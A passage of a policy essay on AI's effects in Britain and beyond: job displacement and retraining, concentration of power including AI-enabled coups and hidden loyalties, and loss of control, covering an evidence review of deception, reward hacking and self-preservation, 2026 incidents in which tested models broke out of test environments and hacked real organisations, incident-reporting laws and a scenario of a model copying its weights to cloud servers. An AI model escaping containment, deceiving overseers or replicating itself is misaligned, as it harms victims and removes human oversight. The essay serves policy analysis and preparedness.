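A simple calculation shows how different amounts of AI displacement would affect unemployment in Britain. It assumes a labour force of 34 million people who have a job or are looking for one. Without AI displacement, it assumes 4.1% of them would be unemployed, the OBR's forecast for 2030 as reported in Alliance News' *OBR lowers GDP outlook and sees CPI on target in 2026* (2026). It also assumes that half of the displaced people find new work, as in the two harshest British scenarios, and that the other half keep looking.

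| | One million displaced | Five million displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Still out of work | 500,000 | 2.5 million |
| Rise in the unemployment rate | 1.5 percentage points | 7.4 percentage points |
| Resulting unemployment rate | 5.6% | 11.5% |
| Total unemployed | 1.9 million | 3.9 million |

If one million workers were displaced, unemployment would be only slightly above the 5.33% the OBR expected for 2026. Many people would suffer, but the country would recognise the problem and have institutions to deal with it. If five million were displaced, the rate would be close to its 1984 peak of 11.9%, the highest since the Second World War.

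Job losses can also be estimated from an unemployment rate. The Government Office for Science refers to "recession-era" unemployment without giving a number. About three million people would have to lose their jobs to AI for unemployment to reach 8.5%, as it did in Britain after the financial crisis, and 5.3 million for it to reach its 1984 peak. On either reading, the government's two most severe scenarios involve far more job losses than the one-million case.

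The unemployment rate could understate job losses, because people count as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If one million of the 2.5 million people in the larger case stopped looking, the rate would be 8.8% instead of 11.5%, although just as many people would be out of work. A government that used the rate as its only trigger might act too late or not at all.

The effect of job losses also depends on how quickly they happen. One million losses spread over five years would be 200,000 a year, which normal labour market turnover could largely absorb. If the same number came within six months, many people with similar skills would be competing for the same vacancies.

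### Does retraining fit this scale?

Retraining is a sensible main response to the loss of one million jobs. Britain had a little over 700,000 vacancies in late 2025. If that number held, there would be two to three unemployed people for each vacancy, about the same as then, and courses could help people move to where the jobs are.

There would be about four unemployed people per vacancy if AI displaced three million people, and more than five if it displaced five million. In the five-million case, even an extremely successful government training scheme that raised the share of displaced people who found work from 50% to 60% would leave two million unemployed because of AI and an unemployment rate of about 10%. To reach even that result, employers would have to create another 500,000 jobs, which training alone does not make them do.

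The existing programmes are not designed for either case, because Britain's skills target is mostly for people in work and TechFirst is mostly for people starting their careers. If the government divided TechFirst's entire £187 million among the 2.5 million people still out of work in the larger case, each would get about £75.

Income support costs far more. At an assumed £10,000 per person per year, it would cost £5 billion a year in the one-million case and £25 billion in the five-million case, before counting lost taxes. No British AI programme has a budget close to that size. Retraining therefore suits a future in which tasks change or job losses are moderate, but not the unemployment in the government's own severe scenarios. It would be almost useless if AI could also do the jobs people had retrained for.

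### Waiting for evidence or preparing now

A government has good reasons to wait. Danish workers used chatbots for two years with almost no effect on their pay or hours, and the American decline in entry-level jobs may have causes other than AI. Electricity and personal computers took a long time to change productivity. Taxing AI now would make it more expensive for companies to adopt, and British ministers want the country to adopt it faster than any other in the G7. If mass displacement never came, people would have given up some growth for nothing.

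Governments can also act quickly when they must. In March 2020 the British government announced that it would pay most of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them because of the pandemic. Employers could claim the money a month later, and by May the scheme was supporting almost nine million jobs, more than the five million in the larger case.

But the pandemic scheme is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it kept people attached to jobs that were expected to return, while a job that AI does more cheaply is unlikely to come back. Paying employers would therefore make little sense, and the government would have to support people directly, perhaps for years. Existing benefits are poorly suited to this. A British household with more than £16,000 in savings generally cannot get Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, so many displaced accountants and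 lawyers would have to spend their savings first. The separate allowance for people who have paid enough National Insurance contributions lasts only six months.

Governments that wait for clear evidence may also act too late. Researchers need months to collect and analyse payroll data, while redundancies in the severe British scenarios come suddenly from 2029. Officials have not planned for that. Freedman (2026), in *What's Plan B?*, notes that Alan Milburn's recent report on youth unemployment assumes jobs will be plentiful and offers no alternative if AI makes them scarce. He also quotes the prime minister, Andy Burnham, telling a parliamentary committee that it was "unbelievable" how much more prominent AI had become in his four months in office.

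A government can prepare a measure now and use it only if displacement grows. Parliament could pass a law that relaxes the savings limit and extends benefits if, for example, hiring of people under 25 in exposed occupations falls by a fifth relative to other occupations for two quarters, and the share of redundant workers who find a job within six months falls below 60%. Officials would have to set these thresholds carefully, because overly sensitive ones would be met in an ordinary recession. The law would cost little while displacement stayed small, so the case for waiting hardly applies to it.

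New taxes are harder to prepare. *Global Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence and Artificial Superintelligence* recommends taxing AI capital, which would replace some of the revenue lost from taxes on wages and help pay for social protection. A country that owns little of this capital would collect little from such a tax. Britain could instead tax companies' spending on AI services, wherever the provider is based, but British companies and their customers would probably bear much of the cost. It would also be hard to separate AI from other software, and companies would have an incentive to classify their AI systems as something else.

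## Concentration of power: firms, states and small groups

How much a country could raise by taxing AI depends on who owns it. Ownership is also part of what governments mean by concentration of power, a phrase that covers three situations. A few firms may dominate the market, leaving customers to accept their prices and terms. A few states may control AI that other states need. A small group may use AI to take political power, or to keep it when voters or rivals would otherwise have removed them.

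Definitions often combine firms, states and small groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, defines the risk as a concentration of power and resources "within certain entities or groups". One expert in the study imagined that three large companies could gather a critical mass of data and sell it to a government, which would use it for surveillance. Distinguishing between these groups still matters because a competition authority can break up a company but has no power over a president who refuses to leave office.

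### A few firms

A frontier model is very expensive to train but fairly cheap to copy, which favours companies with many customers. The Government Office for Science expects the largest training runs to cost over a billion dollars by 2027. Such costs keep universities and small organisations out of frontier research, according to *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026).

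In 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). A fault at one of them could disrupt many companies at once. Nvidia had 92% of the market that year for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI.

Competition can be strong even when a few firms hold high market shares. The Government Office for Science describes fierce competition between the leading developers, and cites an estimate that downloadable models match the best closed ones after about three months. It still expects the frontier market to "remain highly concentrated toward 2030", while older capabilities become cheap and widely available. A bank that needs the best available defence against hackers might then have only two or three suppliers, even though a shop that wants a chatbot would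 have plenty.

The office's 2025 scenario report pointed policymakers towards "unilateral conduct regulation", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report*. This means rules on what a dominant firm may do on its own, such as giving one customer exclusive access. Such rules could, for example, stop a cloud company that owns a model from charging rival developers more for the same chips. A 2024 law already lets Britain's competition authority set such rules for the largest digital firms, but the scenario report doesn't commit anyone to using them on AI developers.

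In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) wants competition authorities to once again also prevent companies from becoming too powerful for a democracy. The first American antitrust law, passed in 1890, was partly meant to limit the power of industrialists in this way. Since the 1970s and 1980s, authorities have mainly tried to protect consumers from high prices and poor service.

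This would require different measurements. Regulators often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. A market split equally among four firms scores 2,500, and if two of them merge, the score rises to 3,750. If one of the four buys a power company instead, the AI market's score does not change, even though the firm now controls electricity that its rivals may need.

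The index also misses control through chains of ownership. In Carvalho's example, an investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls companies worth $300 billion in total but has a claim on only about 30% of their value. Carvalho suggests that regulators map such networks before approving a merger. He accepts that regulators could punish companies merely for being successful, which would discourage innovation.

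### A few states

A state becomes dependent on another as its businesses, hospitals and armed forces come to rely on the other's AI systems. If an insurer has replaced its claims assessors with an American model and the US government suspends access during a trade dispute, the insurer no longer has the staff to assess claims by hand. Carvalho compares this to a labour strike that one country can call in another.

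In the Government Office for Science's Transformation Economy scenario, concentration has reduced the "strategic autonomy and economic resilience" of countries outside the core of the AI industry, including Britain. Indian, Norwegian and Chinese officials have similar worries about foreign suppliers.

The usual remedy is to build computing capacity and models at home. Carvalho's examples include Denmark's Gefion supercomputer, SoftBank's machines in Japan and a supercomputer the cloud company Scaleway is building in France. He compares them to British and French nuclear weapons, which gave both countries more bargaining power within a US-led alliance. He thinks the United States would benefit too, since an attack on data centres there would do less damage if American allies had their own.

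However, Gefion and SoftBank's supercomputers use Nvidia chips, so Denmark and Japan are partly replacing dependence on American models with dependence on American hardware. This is still an improvement, because a country with its own computers can keep running its existing models if the supply of new chips stops, whereas a customer of a foreign cloud service can lose access overnight.

National capacity can also be privately owned, as it is with SoftBank and Scaleway, so a country that escapes foreign dominance can still be dominated by a firm of its own. India's subsidised chips for researchers and start-ups address this problem more directly, because they help newcomers compete. But they also let officials decide who gets computing power, and a government could use that to reward its friends.

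### Carvalho's path from market power to the end of democracy

Carvalho argues that these developments could together destroy democracy, even if AI always does what its owners want. He calls this a "tail risk", an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and does not estimate its probability. He assumes that AI will reach human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks and that capable robots will follow. He also assumes that Western governments will not slow AI down, because they are competing with China and need economic growth to pay for pensions and health care. The economic steps in his argument also require the best systems to remain expensive and proprietary.

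1. *Exemptions.* Governments free AI companies from rules on land use, energy, copyright and data protection so that they can build faster.
2. *Merger with the state.* Governments finance the leading companies, limit competition between them and protect their models from theft. Companies and security agencies become so entangled that Carvalho calls them "the AI complex".
3. *Expansion.* With cheap capital and light regulation, the complex buys energy suppliers, chipmakers and software firms. It also raises prices for customers that have replaced their staff and cannot easily go back.
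4. *Political leverage.* The complex pays for lobbying and can deny its opponents access to AI. Governments that have lost income tax revenue have to bargain with it over new taxes.
5. *Independence from workers.* European elites once shared wealth and power partly because strikes and riots threatened production. When AI and robots do the work, a strike no longer hurts the owners.
6. *Less dissent.* Surveillance makes protest dangerous, and personalised virtual worlds keep people occupied.
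7. *Withdrawal.* Elites dismantle public services and stop supporting everyone else. A family with a car factory could convert it to make household robots and grow its own food with them. It would then buy and sell very little, which leaves the state little to tax.

Carvalho thinks a decline in human skills could speed this up and help AI overtake people. When an AI system improves from beating half the entrants in coding competitions to beating 85%, a student has less reason to learn to code. The next generation of programmers is then weaker, companies automate more, and younger students have even less reason to learn.

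The sixth step has the best evidence. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese local governments bought facial recognition systems in response to unrest and that these purchases reduced it. China also exports the technology, especially to autocracies and weak democracies.

### Where the argument could fail

Carvalho considered cheap AI much more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. If anyone could run human-level AI on their own computer, no company could threaten to cut them off. But he argues that power might move to the companies with the most popular applications, or that governments might ban cheap models for security reasons, which would protect the leading firms. The fifth step would still hold, because anyone with enough money could use cheap AI to do without workers.

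The price rises in the third step depend on the leading companies acting together, because otherwise customers could switch to a competitor. Three large suppliers are few enough to make collusion possible, but their current rivalry is evidence against it.

The fifth step depends heavily on robots. Even in Take-Off, the most extreme British scenario, physical work is automated more slowly than office work, and the Government Office for Science expects this automation on a large scale only by about 2040. Electricians, nurses and soldiers could therefore still strike or refuse orders for years after programmers had lost that power, which would give democracies some time to protect their institutions.

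Carvalho's history is also open to question. Fear of unrest was one reason elites extended the vote, but he acknowledges research that emphasises competition between elites. Parties that compete for votes have a reason to offer voters something even if nobody needs the voters' labour. Rulers also sometimes provide for a population they do not depend on. Qatar gets most of its revenue from gas and hardly taxes its citizens, yet it pays generously for their welfare while giving them little political power. This makes Carvalho's prediction of mass destitution less convincing but supports his fear for democracy.

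### How a small group could seize power

A coup normally needs many people's cooperation. Suppose a president loses an election and wants to stay in office. Police officers have to detain the opposition, technicians have to take broadcasters off the air, and civil servants have to keep paying salaries. Each of them can refuse. If AI agents run the networks and the payroll, and drones patrol the streets, far fewer people can refuse.

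The best-known study of this danger, *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson and colleagues, 2025), warns about AI systems built to obey one leader, hidden loyalties that an insider could train into a system many institutions later use, and a few people having exclusive access to AI that excels at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Stead and Hobbs, cited in *PowerBench* (2026), define extreme concentration of power as a group acquiring power, other people losing theirs, and the new arrangement becoming entrenched.

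A small group might not need overwhelming force to seize power. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos spread, such a group could disrupt important digital infrastructure at a critical moment. The attack would help less with running the country afterwards, which still requires some cooperation from its people.

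Davidson and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow the law rather than any individual, that outside experts should check models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions should share access to the most powerful systems. Some developers have adopted rules of their own. Anthropic's policy prohibits helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI's prohibits eroding civic participation.

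*PowerBench* tests how far models help users who want to shift power, and whether this depends on the user's language or nationality, or on whether the user is a person or another AI. Language is worth testing because Piedrahita and colleagues found that eight models favoured democratic values but became more favourable towards authoritarian figures when prompted in Mandarin. Such tests are limited because many of the tasks involved in a coup, such as securing a ministry's network, look ordinary, and because a developer's executives could train a private version of the model without its usual rules.

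Other safeguards restrict governments directly. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes that emergency AI systems shut down automatically after a fixed period, that independent boards be able to withdraw permission for them, and that governments report publicly on how they use AI. For example, a city could use facial recognition for 90 days after a terrorist attack but would need parliament's approval to continue. A single board might still miss a lot. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI systems in different political regimes, finds that fragmented systems, like centralised ones, can support authoritarian practices, and that they evade oversight because they are decentralised.

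Carvalho would also choose some legislators at random from the population, as ancient Athens did for its councils, to make it harder for a narrow elite to control parliament. These legislators would have less expertise and would not have to face voters. Carvalho thinks expertise will matter less once AI can supply it. But legislators who rely on AI for advice may depend on the companies that parliament is supposed to restrain.

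Some researchers doubt that control over AI readily leads to political power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) treats control of computing as at most an enabling condition for authoritarian rule. To consolidate such rule, people must also have a political project, centralise authority by legal or illegal means, and repress or exclude their opponents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment should explain why the available means of correction would fail.

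These are good objections to forecasts based only on who owns the most chips. They are weaker against Davidson and colleagues, whose argument is about the people needed to carry out a political project. Someone must still want to seize power, but that person needs fewer accomplices if AI can do most of the work of repression.

A coup could also lead to a loss of control over AI. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. If so, safeguards against coups would also help prevent a loss of control.

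### When the government writing the list gains the power

A government that warns about concentrated power may itself stand to gain that power. In the Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, a partnership between the US government and the leading American companies holds "extreme power" and directs millions of AI "remote workers" that increase its lead. By 2040, the United States might stop sharing its best systems even with its allies.

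In the scenario, Britain is one of the losers internationally, but its government still gets limited access to these systems months before the public does. During that time, ministers and intelligence agencies would have better AI than the opposition, journalists and the courts. The scenario focuses on Britain's weakness abroad and includes little about the government's advantage at home.

The American order of June 2026 is a modest real example of privileged access. It invites developers to give the government early access to models that are very good at hacking. Its stated purpose is security, but the National Security Agency, which selects the models, also spies on foreign computer networks. If officials used such a model to find a flaw in widely used software, they could tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret for their own operations, and the public would struggle to find out which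 they had done.

Security agencies also often fall outside the rules on AI, as in the EU and South Korea. Governments have reasons for these exceptions, since they cannot publish every detail of their defences. But the exceptions cover the institutions that would be most useful to a leader who wanted to stay in power.

An assessment of this risk would therefore be more credible from a body that does not answer to the executive, such as a parliamentary committee or an audit office. *PowerBench* notes that the United Nations' advisory body on AI, which does not govern a country, does list concentration of power among AI's risks. A national body would also need security clearance and a legal right to inspect the government's systems, so that it would not have to rely on ministers' accounts of what they were doing.

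### Central control or open access?

A serious argument for concentrating AI in a few hands is that criminals would have fewer models to steal and officials would have fewer companies to supervise. Carvalho acknowledges that competition could push companies to take greater risks and neglect safety. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare advanced chips to uranium. They want governments to know where the chips are, protect the weights of the most advanced models and keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists.

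The British Open Frontier scenario illustrates the risks of the alternative. In it, criminals and hostile states use AI to run cyberattacks that last for weeks. Open models also have safety advantages, because independent researchers can examine them thoroughly. But if the argument about Mythos is right, open access could also help a small group seize power.

Central control is more convincing as a way to prevent misuse than as a way to stop a race. If all the American developers merged, they would stop racing each other but could still race China, as happens in Take-Off despite the partnership.

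Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose a monopoly on superintelligence by one state. They argue that such a state could dominate all the others, and that its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, by hacking it or even attacking its data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it could deter states from trying. The threat of sabotage might restrain a government's ambitions abroad, but it offers little protection to that government's own citizens. China, for example, would have hardly any reason to sabotage an American project that threatened only American elections.

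*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* concludes that neither concentration nor wide access is automatically safe, and that the result depends on accountability and whether people can contest decisions. The result also depends on what people get access to. A company can let anyone use a model through a website without releasing the weights. This spreads most of the benefits and lets the company refuse requests for help with weapons, but it also lets the company cut off a newspaper it dislikes. A law could require the company to serve customers on equal terms and give them a right of appeal.

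The case for restricting access to AI is strongest for specific dangerous abilities, such as designing viruses, where few citizens lose political influence if only vetted laboratories have access. Reserving the best general-purpose system for the government and its partners would take far more influence from citizens, because a system that can plan a cyberattack can also help a journalist search a ministry's accounts or an opposition party draft a budget.

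## Loss of human control: evidence, incident reporting and emergency plans

Keeping the most dangerous AI in a few vetted laboratories protects people only if those laboratories can control it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed that, during tests, AI models had acted on outside computer systems without permission. The damage was limited, but the incidents showed that governments had decided little about who must report such an event and who would take charge of a worse one.

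### Sudden and gradual loss of control

The British discussion paper of 2023 described two routes to loss of control, which the International AI Safety Report, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, calls active and passive. In active loss of control, which can happen suddenly, an AI system evades or opposes human oversight. In passive loss of control, people gradually hand over decisions until nobody can oversee them.

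Most official measures address active loss of control. The EU's code of practice covers whether people can still direct, modify or shut down a model. British testers look for self-replication and evasion, and Chinese officials recommend circuit breakers. All of these measures depend on a system doing something it should not. If doctors at a hospital overrule the diagnostic software a little less each year, there is no such event to test for or report.

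South Korea requires human supervision of high-impact AI, and China recommends that people keep the final decision. These are the closest measures to a safeguard against gradual loss of control, but they are weak. A doctor, for example, can approve every recommendation the software makes without being able to judge any of them. A stricter rule could require hospitals to record how often doctors overrule the software and to check once a year that doctors can still work without it.

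### What the studies of AI behaviour support

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published in October 2026, covers only active loss of control involving systems that seek power. "Power" here means resources, self-preservation and freedom from interference, which are useful for almost any goal. The review examines 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to such a loss of control.

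Three of the reviewers independently rated each study's construct validity (whether it really measures the property), content validity (whether it covers the property's full range) and external validity (whether the result would hold outside the experiment). Each rating was "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and the majority rating was used. A single "insufficient" makes a study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, if most ratings are "caution", the property is rated "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the study found against it. If most are "reasonable", it is rated "highly" plausible or implausible.

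Suppose researchers put a model in a fictional company and it lies to its manager in 10% of runs. Construct validity is rated "caution" because the model may only be continuing a story. Content validity is also rated "caution" because one type of lie covers little of what deception can involve. If the company is too artificial for the result to apply to real offices, external validity is rated "insufficient", and the study would count as speculative even if the model had lied in 90% of runs.

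| Property | Judgement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, the broadest base; the models may be following artificial prompts |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but the behaviour is rare |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, and goals that fit training but fail elsewhere | Weakly plausible | Few studies or narrow experiments |
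| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |
| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible | The strongest study found against it, but the result is sensitive to the scoring |

The overall judgement is that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, and it does not mean that the risk is small.

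The reviewers nevertheless recommend sustained investment in testing, because loss of control might be irreversible and the evidence can improve. The studies cover systems released up to mid-2025, and several properties were becoming more pronounced. Weak experiments also do not refute the theoretical argument, since power-seeking may emerge only in more capable systems. But the reviewers do not want regulators to divert resources from risks with better evidence.

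Another of their reasons is that nobody could responsibly release a model onto the internet to see whether it spreads. Researchers may therefore never get realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties, whose ratings on the scale could stay low even as the danger grows. The reviewers also chose studies partly for their influence, which biases the ratings upward because striking results attract more attention than null ones. Even with this bias, the evidence reached only "weakly plausible".

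### What happened in the summer of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the police without knowing whose models were responsible. Observers told Booth that this was the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

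Anthropic then reviewed its records of more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which a Claude model had reached the internet and entered a real organisation's systems, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and two of them had not noticed anything, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. On 4 August the AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing of a Claude model. The Chinese model Kimi K3 also got out of one of the institute's test environments.

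These cases show that frontier models can attack real systems without a person choosing the target, and that leading laboratories can fail to contain their models. They also show that both the developer and the victim may miss an attack for months.

These incidents are much weaker evidence that the models had goals of their own. The tests were about hacking, and the testers had deliberately turned off the models' safeguards against it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a contractor's misconfigured environment was connected to the internet in Anthropic's three cases, and that the testers had provided internet access on purpose in the institute's case. A model that attacks the wrong computer may be carrying out its task badly. One of Anthropic's models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, and Anthropic was able to suspend all such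 tests on 23 July.

A model in a properly sealed environment may never have had an opportunity to escape, so three in 141,000 is also not a rate of one escape per 47,000 attempts. It provides little evidence of how often a model would escape given the opportunity.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes mild harm and is easy to stop, "bounded" loss of control causes severe harm but can still be stopped, and "strict" loss of control causes severe harm and is very hard to stop. The summer's incidents look like deviation, but the same behaviour inside a power grid could have been a bounded loss of control.

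Some critics object to calling the models "rogue", as in Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about rogue AI steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour rather than managers' decisions may end up helping the company defend itself. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the OpenAI incident.

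The critics are right about responsibility, since people turned off the safeguards and chose how to contain the models. But their explanation fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of an environment meant to be isolated, so better configuration alone may not contain more capable models. Outsiders would also need to see the exact instructions the models received to judge how far the models departed from their task.

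### What American security officials expect

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners for the think tank IST. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. The median respondent gave a 33% probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years.

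People already worried about AI were probably more likely to take part in the survey behind this figure, because the researchers sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. Three of the researchers behind the evidence review are also affiliated with the institute, although that review reached a cautious conclusion. The middle half of the survey answers ranged from 15% to 75%. This spread may be partly due to the wording of the question, which could make one person imagine a single escaped agent and another a machine takeover.

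Other answers suggest that most respondents had a survivable outcome in mind. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the risk of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also report that, of the 56 people who estimated both the risk of catastrophe and the level they considered acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level. This includes 16% who gave the same range for both, so 45% clearly thought the risk too high.

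Asked to name the three greatest AI threats to national security, 39% of respondents included gradual loss of control, in which people slowly cede agency to AI. One respondent feared not knowing "what redundancies AI silently eliminated, and what human skills atrophied".

The practitioners know their own institutions better than the future of AI, so their answers about those institutions are the most useful. They saw no framework or process for turning a warning sign into a decision. They were split on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. The survey closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the incidents cannot explain the practitioners' pessimism.

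### Who must report an incident

The EU and three American states have laws on incident reporting. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | Who must report | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of models with systemic risk, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
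| California | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU deadlines come from the voluntary code of practice, while the AI Act itself requires reports "without undue delay". The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the Illinois law as similar to the other two. The Illinois law's main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike a duty to report incidents, an audit could reveal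 poor containment before an incident happens.

The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt in the summer's incidents, so California probably could not have required reports on most of them. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits them better because it does not require an injury.

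Short deadlines also help little if nobody notices the incident. Anthropic published its findings a week after it suspended its tests, but about three months after the earliest cases. A 72-hour limit that starts on discovery would not have shortened that delay, but a duty to monitor test environments might have.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU, but only up to about €1 million for one violation in California.

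### Does the AI Act cover tests?

The European Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October 2026, after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said such requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the Commission also convened its panel of independent scientists for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

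By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The main legal difficulty, raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), is whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this leaves the Commission without authority over the incidents.

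There are two possible replies. The weaker one is that the exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", and an attack on a real company has real-world effects. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an accident well. The more promising reply comes from Bloomberg's sources, who say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The violation would then be the company's poor risk assessment, and the escape would be evidence of it.

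The answer may also differ between models, because the exemption is strongest for a research model used only inside the company, like one of Anthropic's three, and much weaker for a model already on sale at the time of the test. If the lawyers are right, the law would apply least when developers turn off a new model's safeguards to see what it can do, one of the riskiest moments in its development.

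Even with a clear legal basis, the AI Office would have limited capacity. Before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

### Risk registers and emergency plans

Reports are useful only if the government that receives them can respond. Many governments use a national risk register to help decide what to prepare for. The register ranks possible emergencies, such as floods, pandemics and power cuts, by likelihood and impact.

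The British register treats AI as a chronic problem that makes other risks worse (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*). It does not treat loss of control over AI as an emergency of this kind. The confidential assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and any with an annual likelihood below 1 in 100,000.

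The register requires an estimate that officials can defend, and experts disagree too much about AI to provide one. This is a bigger obstacle than the likelihood limit. The American officials' median of 33% over ten years is equivalent to about 4% a year, almost 4,000 times the limit, so the risk would still qualify even if they overestimated it a hundredfold. The two-year horizon is also a problem, because a government may need longer than that to pass a law and train people.

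Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting from what a government must be able to do, an approach that defence planners already use:

1. Planners choose a wide range of scenarios. For each of four threats (loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks), they vary three factors, such as whether the harm is intended, which gives eight combinations.
2. They list capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as "contain" and "computing power".
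3. For every scenario, they ask whether each capability applies, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything else could replace it. They then rate its effectiveness and side effects.
4. They choose a rule, such as "prepare whatever helps in most scenarios and rarely backfires", and see which capabilities come first.

In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so they treat the results as illustrative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. This suggests a government could begin preparing before it agrees on how likely the danger is. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitutes, so a gap in any one of them could make the whole response fail. Existing institutions could handle more of the biological and cyber scenarios.

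The method works best for sudden emergencies, because the researchers preferred scenarios with a clear trigger. It is less suited to gradual loss of control, which has no clear starting point at which to call a meeting.

China's national emergency response plan has included AI security since 2025. In their 2026 study of emergency preparedness in China, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues focus on frontier safety policies, in which developers state what precautions they would take if their models showed particular dangerous capabilities. These policies could give officials an agreed set of warning signs, but they cover the developer's response. A ministry would still need its own plan for a model that had already left the developer's servers. Zhou Hui's proposal to let the central government suspend dangerous development would provide part of the missing authority.

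### From detection to decision: a British example

Any government could test itself against a case that Mengesha and colleagues mention, in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud servers. Suppose this happens at the London office of an American developer on a Friday night, and the servers are in Britain and two other countries.

1. *Detection.* The developer's software flags a large transfer, and an engineer confirms on Saturday that the model's weights have left the building. This depends on the developer's own diligence, because Britain has no controls on how companies use AI internally. The cloud companies see only a paying customer.
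2. *Report.* The developer may call the AI Security Institute, but no British law requires it to report the incident. Under the EU code it would have five days, if the model is covered at all. California might not require a report, since nobody is hurt.
3. *Verification.* The institute's experts need the model and its logs to work out what the copies can do. They have the skills but no legal right to either. If the company's lawyers object, ministers have to rely on the company's summary.
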